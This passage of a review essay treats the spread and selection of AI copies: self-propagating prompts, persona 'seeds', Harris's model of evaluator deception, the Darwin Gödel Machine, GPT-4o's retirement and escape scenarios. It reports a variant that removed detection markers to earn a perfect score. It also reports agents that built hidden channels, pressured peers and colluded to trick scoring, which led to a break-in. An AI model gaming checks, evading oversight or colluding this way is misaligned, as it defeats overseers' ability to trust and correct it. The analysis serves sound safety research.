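Papadopoulos and colleagues studied texts that include instructions for copying them. They asked a language model to write many such texts, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best. Some texts promoted a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and others told the agent to perform an action.

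Texts promoting a belief often kept spreading while the belief faded from them. Each agent reworded the message and blended it with its existing instructions. One text originally contained a request to take a position on AI rights, but after it had passed through many agents, only the request to continue the chain remained. Similarly, Hintze's lineage of self-replicating models accumulated errors in facts that did not affect its reproduction. The texts that kept their content usually included an instruction to copy them word for word.

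The researchers passed four action texts along chains of 20 agents, letting only successful versions continue. The texts changed occasionally, and when the researchers tried the surviving versions on new agents, some spread better than the originals. Useful changes included naming a particular agent as the source and softening the commands. This is natural selection in Lewontin's sense, acting on the texts while the weights of the agents that carry them stay the same.

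Self-spreading ideas look like a weak threat so far. Adding a short warning about them to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission. The researchers then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning, but none of more than 150 spread beyond a single step. Susceptibility varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

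Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched for such texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed intended to start a chain. In nearly every case, a few automated accounts had written most of the related posts, and when those accounts stopped posting, the others soon did too. A few agents had obeyed the original posts, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had picked up the idea from those agents.

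### Personas that people pass on

People can also carry a text from one chatbot to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that talked about spirals, awakening and their own consciousness, and encouraged users to help create more such characters. Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a surge in early April, mostly among users of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o.

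The users posted short prompts, called "seeds", meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. They also posted longer files, called "spores", which described one particular persona so that it could reappear later or on another company's model. Some also published long manifestos intended to end up in the training data of future models.

Lopez's evidence consists of case reports from hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, with only a few full transcripts. People who post about their chatbot's awakening are not typical users, and nobody counted the seeds that failed. Lopez did try a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. This is some evidence of heredity, but the test was small and informal, and it did not measure how often such personas appear without a seed.

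The personas' resemblance to one another is also weak evidence of common descent. Lopez thinks ChatGPT 4o produced them without any seed, so two similar ones may have arisen separately from the same weights. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed similar themes in the self-spreading texts from their own experiment and checked where the themes came from. Consciousness and persistence came up in 96 percent of the texts a model had just written from scratch and in 99 percent of those that had gone through selection. In that experiment, at least, most of the resemblance came from what the model already tended to write.

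If anything is replicating here, it is the text. The weights don't change when a user pastes in a seed, and the chatbot that responds to it has the same weights as millions of others that never do. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, compares the persona to a symptom and the underlying pattern of information to the virus. A persona may therefore be sincerely kind even though the text behind it spreads by harming people.

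According to the same reply, the harm will depend on how the text travels. A persona that relies on a long relationship with one user does better if that user stays well, but a manifesto depends on its user only until it is posted online. If chatbots passed such texts directly to each other, selection would no longer penalise harm to humans. The reply's account also implies that distinct strains will develop, each suited to one route, so it would count against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026.

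A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* doubted that "parasite" was the right word, because users who believe a persona is conscious may be trying to help it. This matters for judging the users, but selection depends on how often people copy the text, whatever their reasons.

### What horizontal transmission does to selection

A selfish habit can spread much faster by horizontal transmission, between existing copies, than by reproduction. The Cape honeybee clone grew only as fast as its workers could lay eggs and find new hives, but an AI copy can adopt a way of cheating as soon as it reads about it. Having the same weights makes this worse, because a text that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others.

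But the same process weakens selection among the copies. If every copy can imitate a profitable trick at once, the copy that discovered it soon loses its advantage. Cumulative selection, which builds one improvement on another, works best when lines of descent stay separate long enough for the better ones to displace the others. In Pilgrim's markets, each new agent took its instructions from a single parent, so the researchers could trace every lineage. Each agent in Vaid's networks read six neighbours at once, so its behaviour had no single parent. *Persona Parasitology* similarly argues that texts can mix freely, unlike the genes of most parasites, although it guesses that a persona with a strong identity would resist mixing.

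The effect on groups can be large. In the earlier example of two groups of a hundred copies, 80 percent cooperated in one group and 20 percent in the other, which gave a relatedness of 0.36 for cooperation. Suppose that in each round a tenth of all copies drop their own habit and adopt that of a copy picked at random from both groups. The difference between the groups then shrinks by a tenth per round, and because relatedness depends on the square of that difference, after $t$ rounds it is

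$$r_t = 0.36 \times 0.81^t$$

if nothing else changes. After three rounds it is 0.19, already below the 0.2 that cooperation needed in order to spread.

Imitation within a group has the opposite effect, because it makes members more alike and groups more distinct. Suppose there are many teams, half with an accepted cheat in their records and half with only honest work, and their members cheat at Vaid's rates of 94 and 4 percent. The relatedness of teammates for cheating would then be 0.81, higher than the 0.75 between full sisters in an ant colony. Since every copy has the same weights, all of that relatedness would come from what the teams had read.

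## Who decides which AI copies are run

A copy that learns a profitable trick gains an evolutionary advantage only if more copies with that trick are then run, and at present people nearly always decide whether that happens. When a customer opens a conversation, the developer's software starts a copy from the stored weights. That copy normally leaves no descendants when the conversation ends, however well it did.

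Customer demand largely determines how many copies of a model run, and developers decide which model becomes the basis of the next. These decisions are partly independent, so a model could serve millions of people and have no successor, while an experimental model that was never sold could become the ancestor of a long series. Models compete at both points, because customers can switch to a rival, and a developer that keeps an old model running has fewer computers for a new one.

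### Closed models, open models and independent copies

How much control people have depends on who holds the weights and who supplies the computers.

| Setting | Who starts copies | Who makes variants | Who can end a lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer, in response to demand | The developer, and customers who fine-tune through its service | The developer |
| Openly released model | Anyone with the weights and a suitable machine | Anyone with the weights | Nobody, once enough people have downloaded it |
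| Copies that obtain their own computing power | The copies | The copies, if they alter what they pass on | Only somebody who can find and remove every copy |

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o and three other old models from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop on the same day, 14 January 2027. OpenAI applies the same rule to the models it will shut down in April. So a customer's variant can't keep running after its base model is shut down, however useful it is. A customer who still has the training texts could use them to fine-tune a different model, which would carry some of the variant's traits into a new lineage.

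A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer end the model's lineage. Other people can keep running the model, alter it and publish the result, even after the developer has lost interest or gone bankrupt. People still supply every machine and choose what runs on it, but no single person or organization can make that choice for all of them. Boudry finds this case of many breeders less worrying than Müller and colleagues do.

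A copy that earned money to rent computers, or broke into them, could multiply without anyone's approval. Customers' preferences would then matter only to the extent that the copy depended on customers for income.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris models a future in which AI systems design their successors while people still control the computers. Part of this is already happening. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic said the trend could lead to a model that builds its own successor with little human input, but people still choose which models to train and release.

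In Harris's model, every possible program is a node on an infinite tree, and its branches lead to the programs it might design. Program $m$ designs program $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, which depends only on how $m$ works. People set $f_m$, the fitness of program $m$, by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, the amount of program $n$ in the next generation is

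$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

People can therefore refuse to run what a program designs, but they can't control what it designs.

A program's own fitness poorly predicts how its lineage will do. Suppose program A is excellent at its job, so people run three successors for every copy of it, but those successors are mediocre and get only one successor each. Program B gets one successor per copy, but its descendants then increase by 20 percent per generation. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stays the same size, so B's overtakes it in the eighth.

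Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the size of the lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of program $n$. The exponent is 1 for A and 1.2 for B, and a lineage with a higher exponent eventually crowds out one with a lower exponent.

The exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but can't rise, because it already reflects the program's most successful branch. Harris gives an example in which each program has two possible successors, one better and one worse, and the size of the change halves every generation. The original program has a fitness of 1. A descendant that improved once and then got worse has a fitness of 1.25, and its descendants can never exceed 1.5. That lineage shrinks to a negligible share of the population,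 because the programs that improved at every step approach a fitness of 2.

### Why fitness need not rise

When offspring match their parents exactly, selection raises mean fitness whenever fitness varies. The increase per generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. If half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 2, the mean rises from 1.5 to about 1.67 in one generation.

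Programs that redesign their successors break this rule, because the inheritance term of the Price equation can outweigh the gain from selection. In Harris's simplest example, each program can design only one particular successor, so people never have two designs to choose between. If each design is worse than the one before, fitness falls towards zero.

An engineer would go back to the older program. In Harris's model, this is possible only if programs propose copies of themselves as successors. He shows that a strong version of this condition, which he calls locking, is enough to make fitness rise. Under locking, every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest value that any lineage can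 reach.

If $\eta$ is 0.1, for example, unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their descendants to locked lines in each generation, so they can multiply at most nine tenths as fast as a locked line at the maximum fitness. Locked lines close to that maximum keep all their descendants and take over.

A weaker condition requires only that each program have some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This puts a lower bound on long-run growth, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

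Locking protects the best design found so far but ends redesign, because the final population consists almost entirely of programs that only copy themselves. Some of the small language models that Hintze bred reached a similar state on their own when they stopped mutating. Locking also depends on people always valuing a locked program as highly as they did at first, and developers don't treat old models that way. For example, OpenAI retired the original GPT-4o even though it could run it again at any time.

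High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. One badly behaved program may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even when nearly all the others are close to maximum fitness. And if fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can remain a large part of the population even with locking.

### When deceiving the evaluators pays

Fitness in this model is whatever makes people run more of a program's descendants, which may not be what benefits them. Harris considers a case in which evaluators reward both genuine ability and success in misleading them:

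$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Here $f_C$ is the contribution of ability to fitness and $f_D$ is that of deception. Harris assumes that a program can have any combination of the two, and that deceptive and honest programs are equally good at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, total fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Since total fitness is the sum of $f_C$ and $f_D$, it is highest only when both are, so selection favours programs that are both the most able and the most successful at deception.

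The size of the fitness advantage from deception affects only how long deceptive programs take to spread. Suppose ability gives every program a fitness of 10, and one program in a thousand is deceptive. If deception adds 2, deceptive programs make up half of the population after about 38 generations. If it adds 0.1, they take nearly 700. At a few releases a year, 700 generations would take more than a century, but an automated system that produced a new generation every few hours could complete them within a year.

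The result holds only if deception increases fitness on average. Suppose a program gains 1 unit of fitness when its deception succeeds and loses 10 when evaluators catch it. Deception then increases fitness only if evaluators catch it less than one time in eleven. If they always catch it more often than that, $f_D$ is highest for honest programs, and by the same theorem selection favours honesty. Boudry thinks AI companies are in this situation, since they retrain models that misbehave. But some forms of deception are harder to detect than others, and selection would favour any that evaluators caught less than one time in eleven.

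Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do, and nobody merges two programs or reuses part of an old one. Real copies influence one another through shared notes, and developers merge models. The model therefore can't show whether copies would act against one another. Its result about deception concerns the people who decide what to run, rather than other copies.

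As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. He acknowledges that they could still evolve to exploit flaws in the test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how objective scores can work in practice. It describes a system that breeds coding agents, each consisting of a language model and code that controls how the model works. The code varied between agents, including the tools for viewing and editing files and the steps the agent followed to solve a problem, while the model's weights stayed the same. Each new agent inherited its parent's code with one new feature.

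The system started with a single agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from an archive of agents and showed that parent the records of its own test results. The parent proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code to add it. Agents with higher scores or fewer working offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance. The system discarded new agents that could no longer edit code. The best agent it found solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

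Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without an archive, so that only the latest working agent could have offspring. This version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Two agents in the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, so immediate fitness was misleading here, as it is in Harris's model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides evolution with a measure of a whole branch of descendants, similar to the lineage exponent.

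Lewontin's three conditions all held in this experiment, but agents competed only for turns as parents. The archive only grew, so one agent's success never removed another. The agents could not harm each other, and Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour. The gains also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent, which suggests that most of the changes were real improvements.

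In a separate experiment, a variant did game its score. The language model sometimes invented the results of tools it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve agents that prevented this. An automatic check looked for certain markers in the agents' records. After only two modifications in its lineage, one variant earned a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. It still invented results, but the check could no longer detect them. Another variant reached 1.67 without gaming the check.

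This is a clear limit on Harris's remedy. No human judged these agents, so pleasing or persuading people gave them no selective advantage. Anyone who trusted the perfect score would still have been misled, and a high score also makes an agent more likely to become a parent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when it was not hidden.

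People can also inspect the highest-scoring variants, but discarding every one they catch cheating would select for variants that deceive inspectors, which objective scores were meant to avoid. It seems better to use each case of cheating to fix the test for all variants. Even then, nobody knows how to score some traits, probably including how a system would treat people if it had power over them.

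People also controlled the rule for choosing parents in this experiment, since agents could rewrite their own code but not that rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents change it, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An agent that could edit the rule for choosing parents might give itself more offspring without getting better at anything. This would be selfish towards its fellow variants, and selection by score could no longer limit it.

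### The return of GPT-4o

Harris's worry about human judgement also applies outside formal tests, since people may keep a model running because they are fond of it. Hendrycks expected selfish traits to include being charming enough that people would object to a shutdown. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, when users objected to its removal from ChatGPT.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported within a week that the model was back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted he had underestimated how much users cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. Altman also said that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep offering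 old models.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how attached some people were, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. OpenAI said these users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

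GPT-4o lasted longer in the API. OpenAI shut down its oldest version there on 23 October 2026 and will shut down the rest in January. Some users are still campaigning to save the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the weights. If OpenAI agreed, GPT-4o's admirers could run it for as long as they liked.

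So users' preference for a model's personality prolonged its use, and the model didn't need to want this. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, but the return of one model doesn't show that warmer variants leave more copies or successors than colder ones. To show that selection favours models that users become attached to, researchers would need to compare many models that differ in this trait. They would have to find that the models with more attached users are run for longer or have more successors, and that those successors inherit the trait.

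There is some evidence that AI models inherit traits from earlier ones. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The developer deliberately bred a popular trait into later models, which allowed it to retire the original. The trait may therefore outlast the model that users wanted to save. Users can copy such traits too. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attempts made just before the retirement.

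### Copies that start their own copies

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that neither of two 2025 studies showed that AI models could keep copying themselves without human help against realistic obstacles. However, some models could copy themselves to other devices in simplified tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

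A population of self-copying models can last only if each copy, on average, starts at least one more before somebody removes it or it loses its computing power. If 100 copies leave an average of 0.8 successors each, about one copy will remain after 20 generations. Selection can act during that time, but only over a few generations and on a shrinking number of copies.

Even a lasting population would not evolve if every copy passed on exactly the same file. Heritable differences might come from people, or from copies that altered their successors or handed down their notes. If several models were spreading at once, selection could begin without any mutation, and would favour those that copied themselves fastest or were hardest to find.

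Such a population would start with traits that developers had chosen. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still have much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors, and suggests that docile AI systems might stay docile for some time after escaping human control. But for an AI system, docility largely means following instructions, so docility would not protect anyone if a criminal had started the first copy and told it to spread.

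## Whether groups of AI copies are selected as colonies are

People mostly choose which model to run, but they could also choose between whole groups of copies, as Muir chose between cages of hens. Ant colonies undergo selection as groups without a breeder, because they produce daughter colonies themselves. A group of AI copies may cooperate just as closely as an ant colony but never produce another group, and in that case selection cannot act at the colony level.

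### What makes a group a unit of selection

According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), a group becomes a new unit of selection when reproduction and heredity work at the level of the group, meaning that parent groups produce offspring groups that resemble them.

Selection between groups can't explain how groups first acquire the ability to reproduce, because it requires groups that already reproduce, as Rainey pointed out in his earlier paper. His answer is that their surroundings can at first cause them to reproduce. He imagines a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed carries a mat of cells grown from one founder. When a mat gets too heavy it sinks, and a cell from another mat may settle on the empty reed and grow into a new mat. The mats differ from one another, reproduce and resemble their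 parents, although the bacteria have no ability of their own to form such groups.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tried something similar in the laboratory. They grew 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red cells and faster-growing green cells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the mixture lasted, even though green cells still grew faster inside each community.

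An operator could do the same for AI copies by keeping teams apart, starting new teams with the best teams' instructions and notes, and shutting down the rest. Colony-level selection can act on groups of copies that don't reproduce by themselves, but someone or something has to reproduce them as groups.

### Four candidates

The AI counterpart to a colony might be a team of agents working on one task, the copies that a company runs, a developer's line of models, or a group of copies that sustains itself outside human control.

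| Group | Do groups differ? | Do new groups inherit the difference? | Do groups multiply or die by performance? | Can members reproduce on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | Yes | Yes, through the queen and her mates | Yes | In many species workers can have sons; in some they are sterile |
| Team of agents on one task | Yes, in instructions and notes | Only if somebody passes these on | Rarely, since most teams end with the task | Not unless the software lets them start copies |
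| Company's fleet | Yes | Seldom, since few fleets have offspring | Fleets grow and shrink, but seldom found new ones | No |
| Developer's line of models | Yes | Yes, through weights, data and methods | Partly, but there are few lines | Not while the developer holds the weights |
| Self-sustaining group | Possibly | Yes, if founders take their weights and notes along | Yes, if the groups stay separate | Yes |

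Teams of agents are the easiest of these to turn into colonies, because an operator can start hundreds of them and compare the results. But even a system that describes the group as its unit of evolution may not select groups. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, bred coding agents in pairs. Both parents' work records went into a common pool, and each parent then used the pool to write an improved version of itself. The system ranked possible parents by

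$$\text{score} = \alpha\sqrt{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test problems an agent solves and $n$ measures how much the set of problems it solves differs from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and an $n$ of 0.25 scores 0.30. A weaker but more unusual agent, with 0.5 and 0.49, scores 0.35 and ranks above it.

Sharing between branches improved the results. After 30 rounds with two new agents each, the best agent solved 71.0 percent of a set of software problems, compared with 56.7 percent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that also produced 60 agents but shared nothing between branches. But an agent's score doesn't depend on its partner's performance. The two new agents from each round enter the archive separately, and the next pair may come from anywhere in it. An agent that helped its partner but solved fewer problems itself would become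 a parent less often. To select pairs as colonies, the system would have to score their joint work and copy the winning pairs together.

A company's fleet of copies lasts longer than a team. Two companies that rent the same model may run quite different fleets because their instructions, tools and stored memories differ. But a successful company usually just runs more copies, which is like a colony adding workers. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense.

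He thinks AI could change that. If a portable AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy it elsewhere, and the copy would recruit new people and run a similar business. Competition would then favour the businesses that most reliably produced others like themselves. Shop chains already do something like this when they open identical branches, though head office normally decides which branches to open.

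A developer's line of models has the strongest heredity, since each release can inherit weights, training data or methods from the last. It is less clear whether the line reproduces. Rainey says that current language models persist without descent, because developers retrain and update them, and he compares this to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits. His account fits a single model under constant revision fairly well, but it fits less well when a developer derives several models from one and later drops some, which looks more like branching descent.

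The bigger difficulty is that selection among only a few groups is weak compared with chance. Ingram and colleagues could compare about 200 mature harvester ant colonies, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. If there are five lines of models and one ends because its owner runs out of money, a fifth of the population is lost for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well its copies cooperated. The lines also borrow heavily from each other, which makes them more alike.

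A self-sustaining group of AI copies would come closest to founding its own daughter groups, but such a group remains hypothetical. Rainey describes a biological precedent in cancers that spread between animals, which occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Each began as the cells of a single animal, escaped its control and became an independent lineage that has evolved over many generations. AI copies that escaped from a developer would similarly have started as part of the developer's system.

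If each new group grew from one escaped copy, its members would share that copy's notes as well as its weights. This would keep relatedness high, as a single founder does in a mat of bacteria. But unlike a sterile worker ant, every member could copy itself. A variant that copied itself and left the work to others could therefore spread within the group. If it could also move between groups, it could outlive the ones it ruined, as the Cape honeybee clone does.

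### Stored weights as queen, running copies as workers

Within a developer's line, the stored weights might be compared to a queen and the running copies to her workers. Most copies leave no descendants when their conversations end. But if they do good work, customers want more of it, and the developer starts more copies from the same weights, just as a worker's diligent foraging helps her mother produce more queens. A selfish habit that one copy develops normally disappears with that copy.

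The file of stored weights is only loosely like a queen. It does not lay eggs or compete, and the developer decides what to do with it. It also doesn't age, so a line of copies can resume years after the last one stopped running. Each copy has all of the stored weights, whereas a worker ant shares only part of its genes with the queen.

*The Pando Problem*, a forum post on what counts as an individual AI, compares AI to a plant instead. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down doesn't fell the others, but the grove is arguably one organism. Likewise, according to the post, one could count each conversation as an individual, or count all the conversations that run on the same weights as one. A weights file that keeps producing identical copies is more like the root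 system than like a queen.

Neither comparison works once the copies' experience changes the weights. An ant that finds a short cut to food cannot alter the genes in her mother's eggs. But in reinforcement learning, copies attempt tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. All copies made from the adjusted weights would be somewhat more inclined to cheat like this.

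A copy in training can therefore pass on a habit without starting any copies itself, as if a worker ant could lay eggs through the queen. Saved memories and work logs can have the same effect if a developer trains a later model on them, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins.

Copies with identical weights won't necessarily be peaceful, because training may not favour helpful habits. Suppose one copy in a team of three tries a trick that gains it 1 point and loses each teammate 1 point. If the developer scores each copy separately, training strengthens the trick, because the losses appear only in the scores of the teammates, which didn't use it. If the developer scores the team as a whole, training weakens the trick, because it loses the team 1 point overall (1 − 2 = −1). The clonal robot teams avoided this problem because a robot that harmed its teammates was also harmed by the same behaviour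 in them.

Animals keep most of what happens to the body out of their eggs and sperm. A developer could try to do the same by screening the records of copies' work before training on them, or by not training on them at all. That would make the copies more like sterile workers, but the developer would lose much of what the copies had learned.

### Shulman's self-sacrificing copies

The fullest argument that copies will form something like insect colonies, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), predates today's language models. It considers emulations, which are programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Biologists instead define superorganisms by anatomy or by where selection acts.

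Shulman mainly argues that emulations willing to be deleted would be extremely productive. A person works far better in some hours than in others. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take under an hour. Employers could also try different kinds of schooling on thousands of copies, keep the most successful as the model for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would want to escape, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted.

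Competition would then favor self-sacrificing lineages. Because emulations are cheap to copy, employers would keep adding them until wages barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on. If a self-sacrificing lineage produced 10 percent more per computer, it could pay up to 10 percent more in rent, and emulations that depended on ordinary wages could no longer afford to run. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it, so Shulman doubted that national laws would hold it back for long.

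He did not think such loyalty would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care about one another.

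Restoring copies from a saved state also keeps them united. Copies with different experiences may develop different goals, and a superorganism can prevent this by replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one. In Lewontin's terms, this removes variation before selection can act on it, and it works equally well whether the copies' values are good or bad.

Such a group could seriously endanger outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on new hardware, so the loss would be no worse for it than the usual deletion and replacement. It could also staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with billions of copies of one loyal individual. Shulman also sees a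 possible benefit in that rival superorganisms could avoid a ruinous race by enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams, with members from each lineage watching the others.

In the abstract of a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects. Part of the argument already describes ordinary practice, since developers start each copy from the same saved weights and end it when its work is done. But because all developers do this, it gives no line of models an advantage over the others. Shulman's argument about competition applies only if there are rivals whose copies resist deletion or whose owners refuse to delete them.

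### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that coordination brings large gains, but doubted that shared values are the cheapest way to achieve it. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade were enough to organise farmers' work, even though farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't earn enough. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would end when it could no longer pay its way. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages robbing them, and applying the same rules among copies would cost little.

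Hanson also thought keeping copies alike would have serious drawbacks. A copy that has adapted to one job may be much better at it than a general-purpose copy, and there may be no easy way to merge what the specialists have learned into one mind. A lineage that constantly returned to a single saved state would innovate less. His evidence on scale comes from biology and business, where values tend to be well integrated within a body or a firm, but much less so within a species or a nation. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than human ones.

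He did concede that many workers in such an economy would be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would agree on values more easily and could coordinate a bit better as a result. This matters more for AI today than the dispute about world-spanning superorganisms, because copies of one model already do a great deal of work side by side.

But shared values don't always produce harmony. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that if every emulation believed the individual comes first, their agreement would give a superorganism no advantage. The advantage depends on whether they put the group first. Anthropic's three copies with rival programming tasks sabotaged each other even though they had the same weights.

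### Cooperation that no colony selected

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared channel during a test of their hacking skills. Their behaviour showed how far copies can cooperate without any history of selection between groups. Two members of the evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published the results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied heavily on AI systems to read the agents' messages and the records of about 1,300 runs, and they warn that these systems were often unreliable.

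Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They looked for a way to trick the automatic scoring, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents gave each other assignments, passed on unfinished work and developed rules about who could change shared files. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing and could mainly benefit the others. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their computing allowance, and sometimes heavily pressured those that hesitated. Some of these experiments ended the volunteer's run.

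This looks like the self-sacrifice in Shulman's paper, but several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. One agent that still hoped to pass cancelled its own experiment minutes before the end because it judged the risk too great. Self-interest explains much of the rest, since a trick that fooled the scoring would have helped nearly every agent. METR had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hours. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the sorting carefully.

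The cooperation also broke down at times. Agents ignored requests to wait, undid each other's work and, in at least one case, accidentally impersonated another agent. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. The group was more united than a crowd of rivals but less united than a single mind, which fits Hanson's concession better than the idea of a fully united superorganism.

Colony-level selection cannot explain any of this. The group had no parent group and did not compete with other groups to found new ones. In early July OpenAI had replaced the system that agents were using to exchange messages, which erased what they had written, and within days agents had built a new message board. The new group resembled the old one because similar agents met similar obstacles. If any large group of these agents would do the same, selection between groups would have almost no variation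 in this behavior to act on.

OpenAI's explanation is shared training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company trains models to divide up work and communicate through an official tool, and that in rare cases agents without the tool improvised their own channels. OpenAI believes this habit began as a generalisation from the teamwork it had trained. Training then reinforced the habit, and serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became more common during one training run.

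A commenter on *The Pando Problem* proposes much the same mechanism. A model that learns to split large jobs among instances of itself may come to expect their cooperation, and may keep cooperating even when people set the instances against each other. *The Pando Problem* argues that similar systems could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict the others' choices from its own likely choice.

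Shared training seems the best explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own review. Identical weights were not necessary, because a second OpenAI model also took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, puts the second model's share of the activity at roughly 5 percent in a summary of the report. Anthropic's experiment shows that identical weights are not sufficient either. A better test would train two otherwise similar models, one with teamwork and one without, and give copies of each the same impossible tasks.

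### Cooperation inside, harm outside

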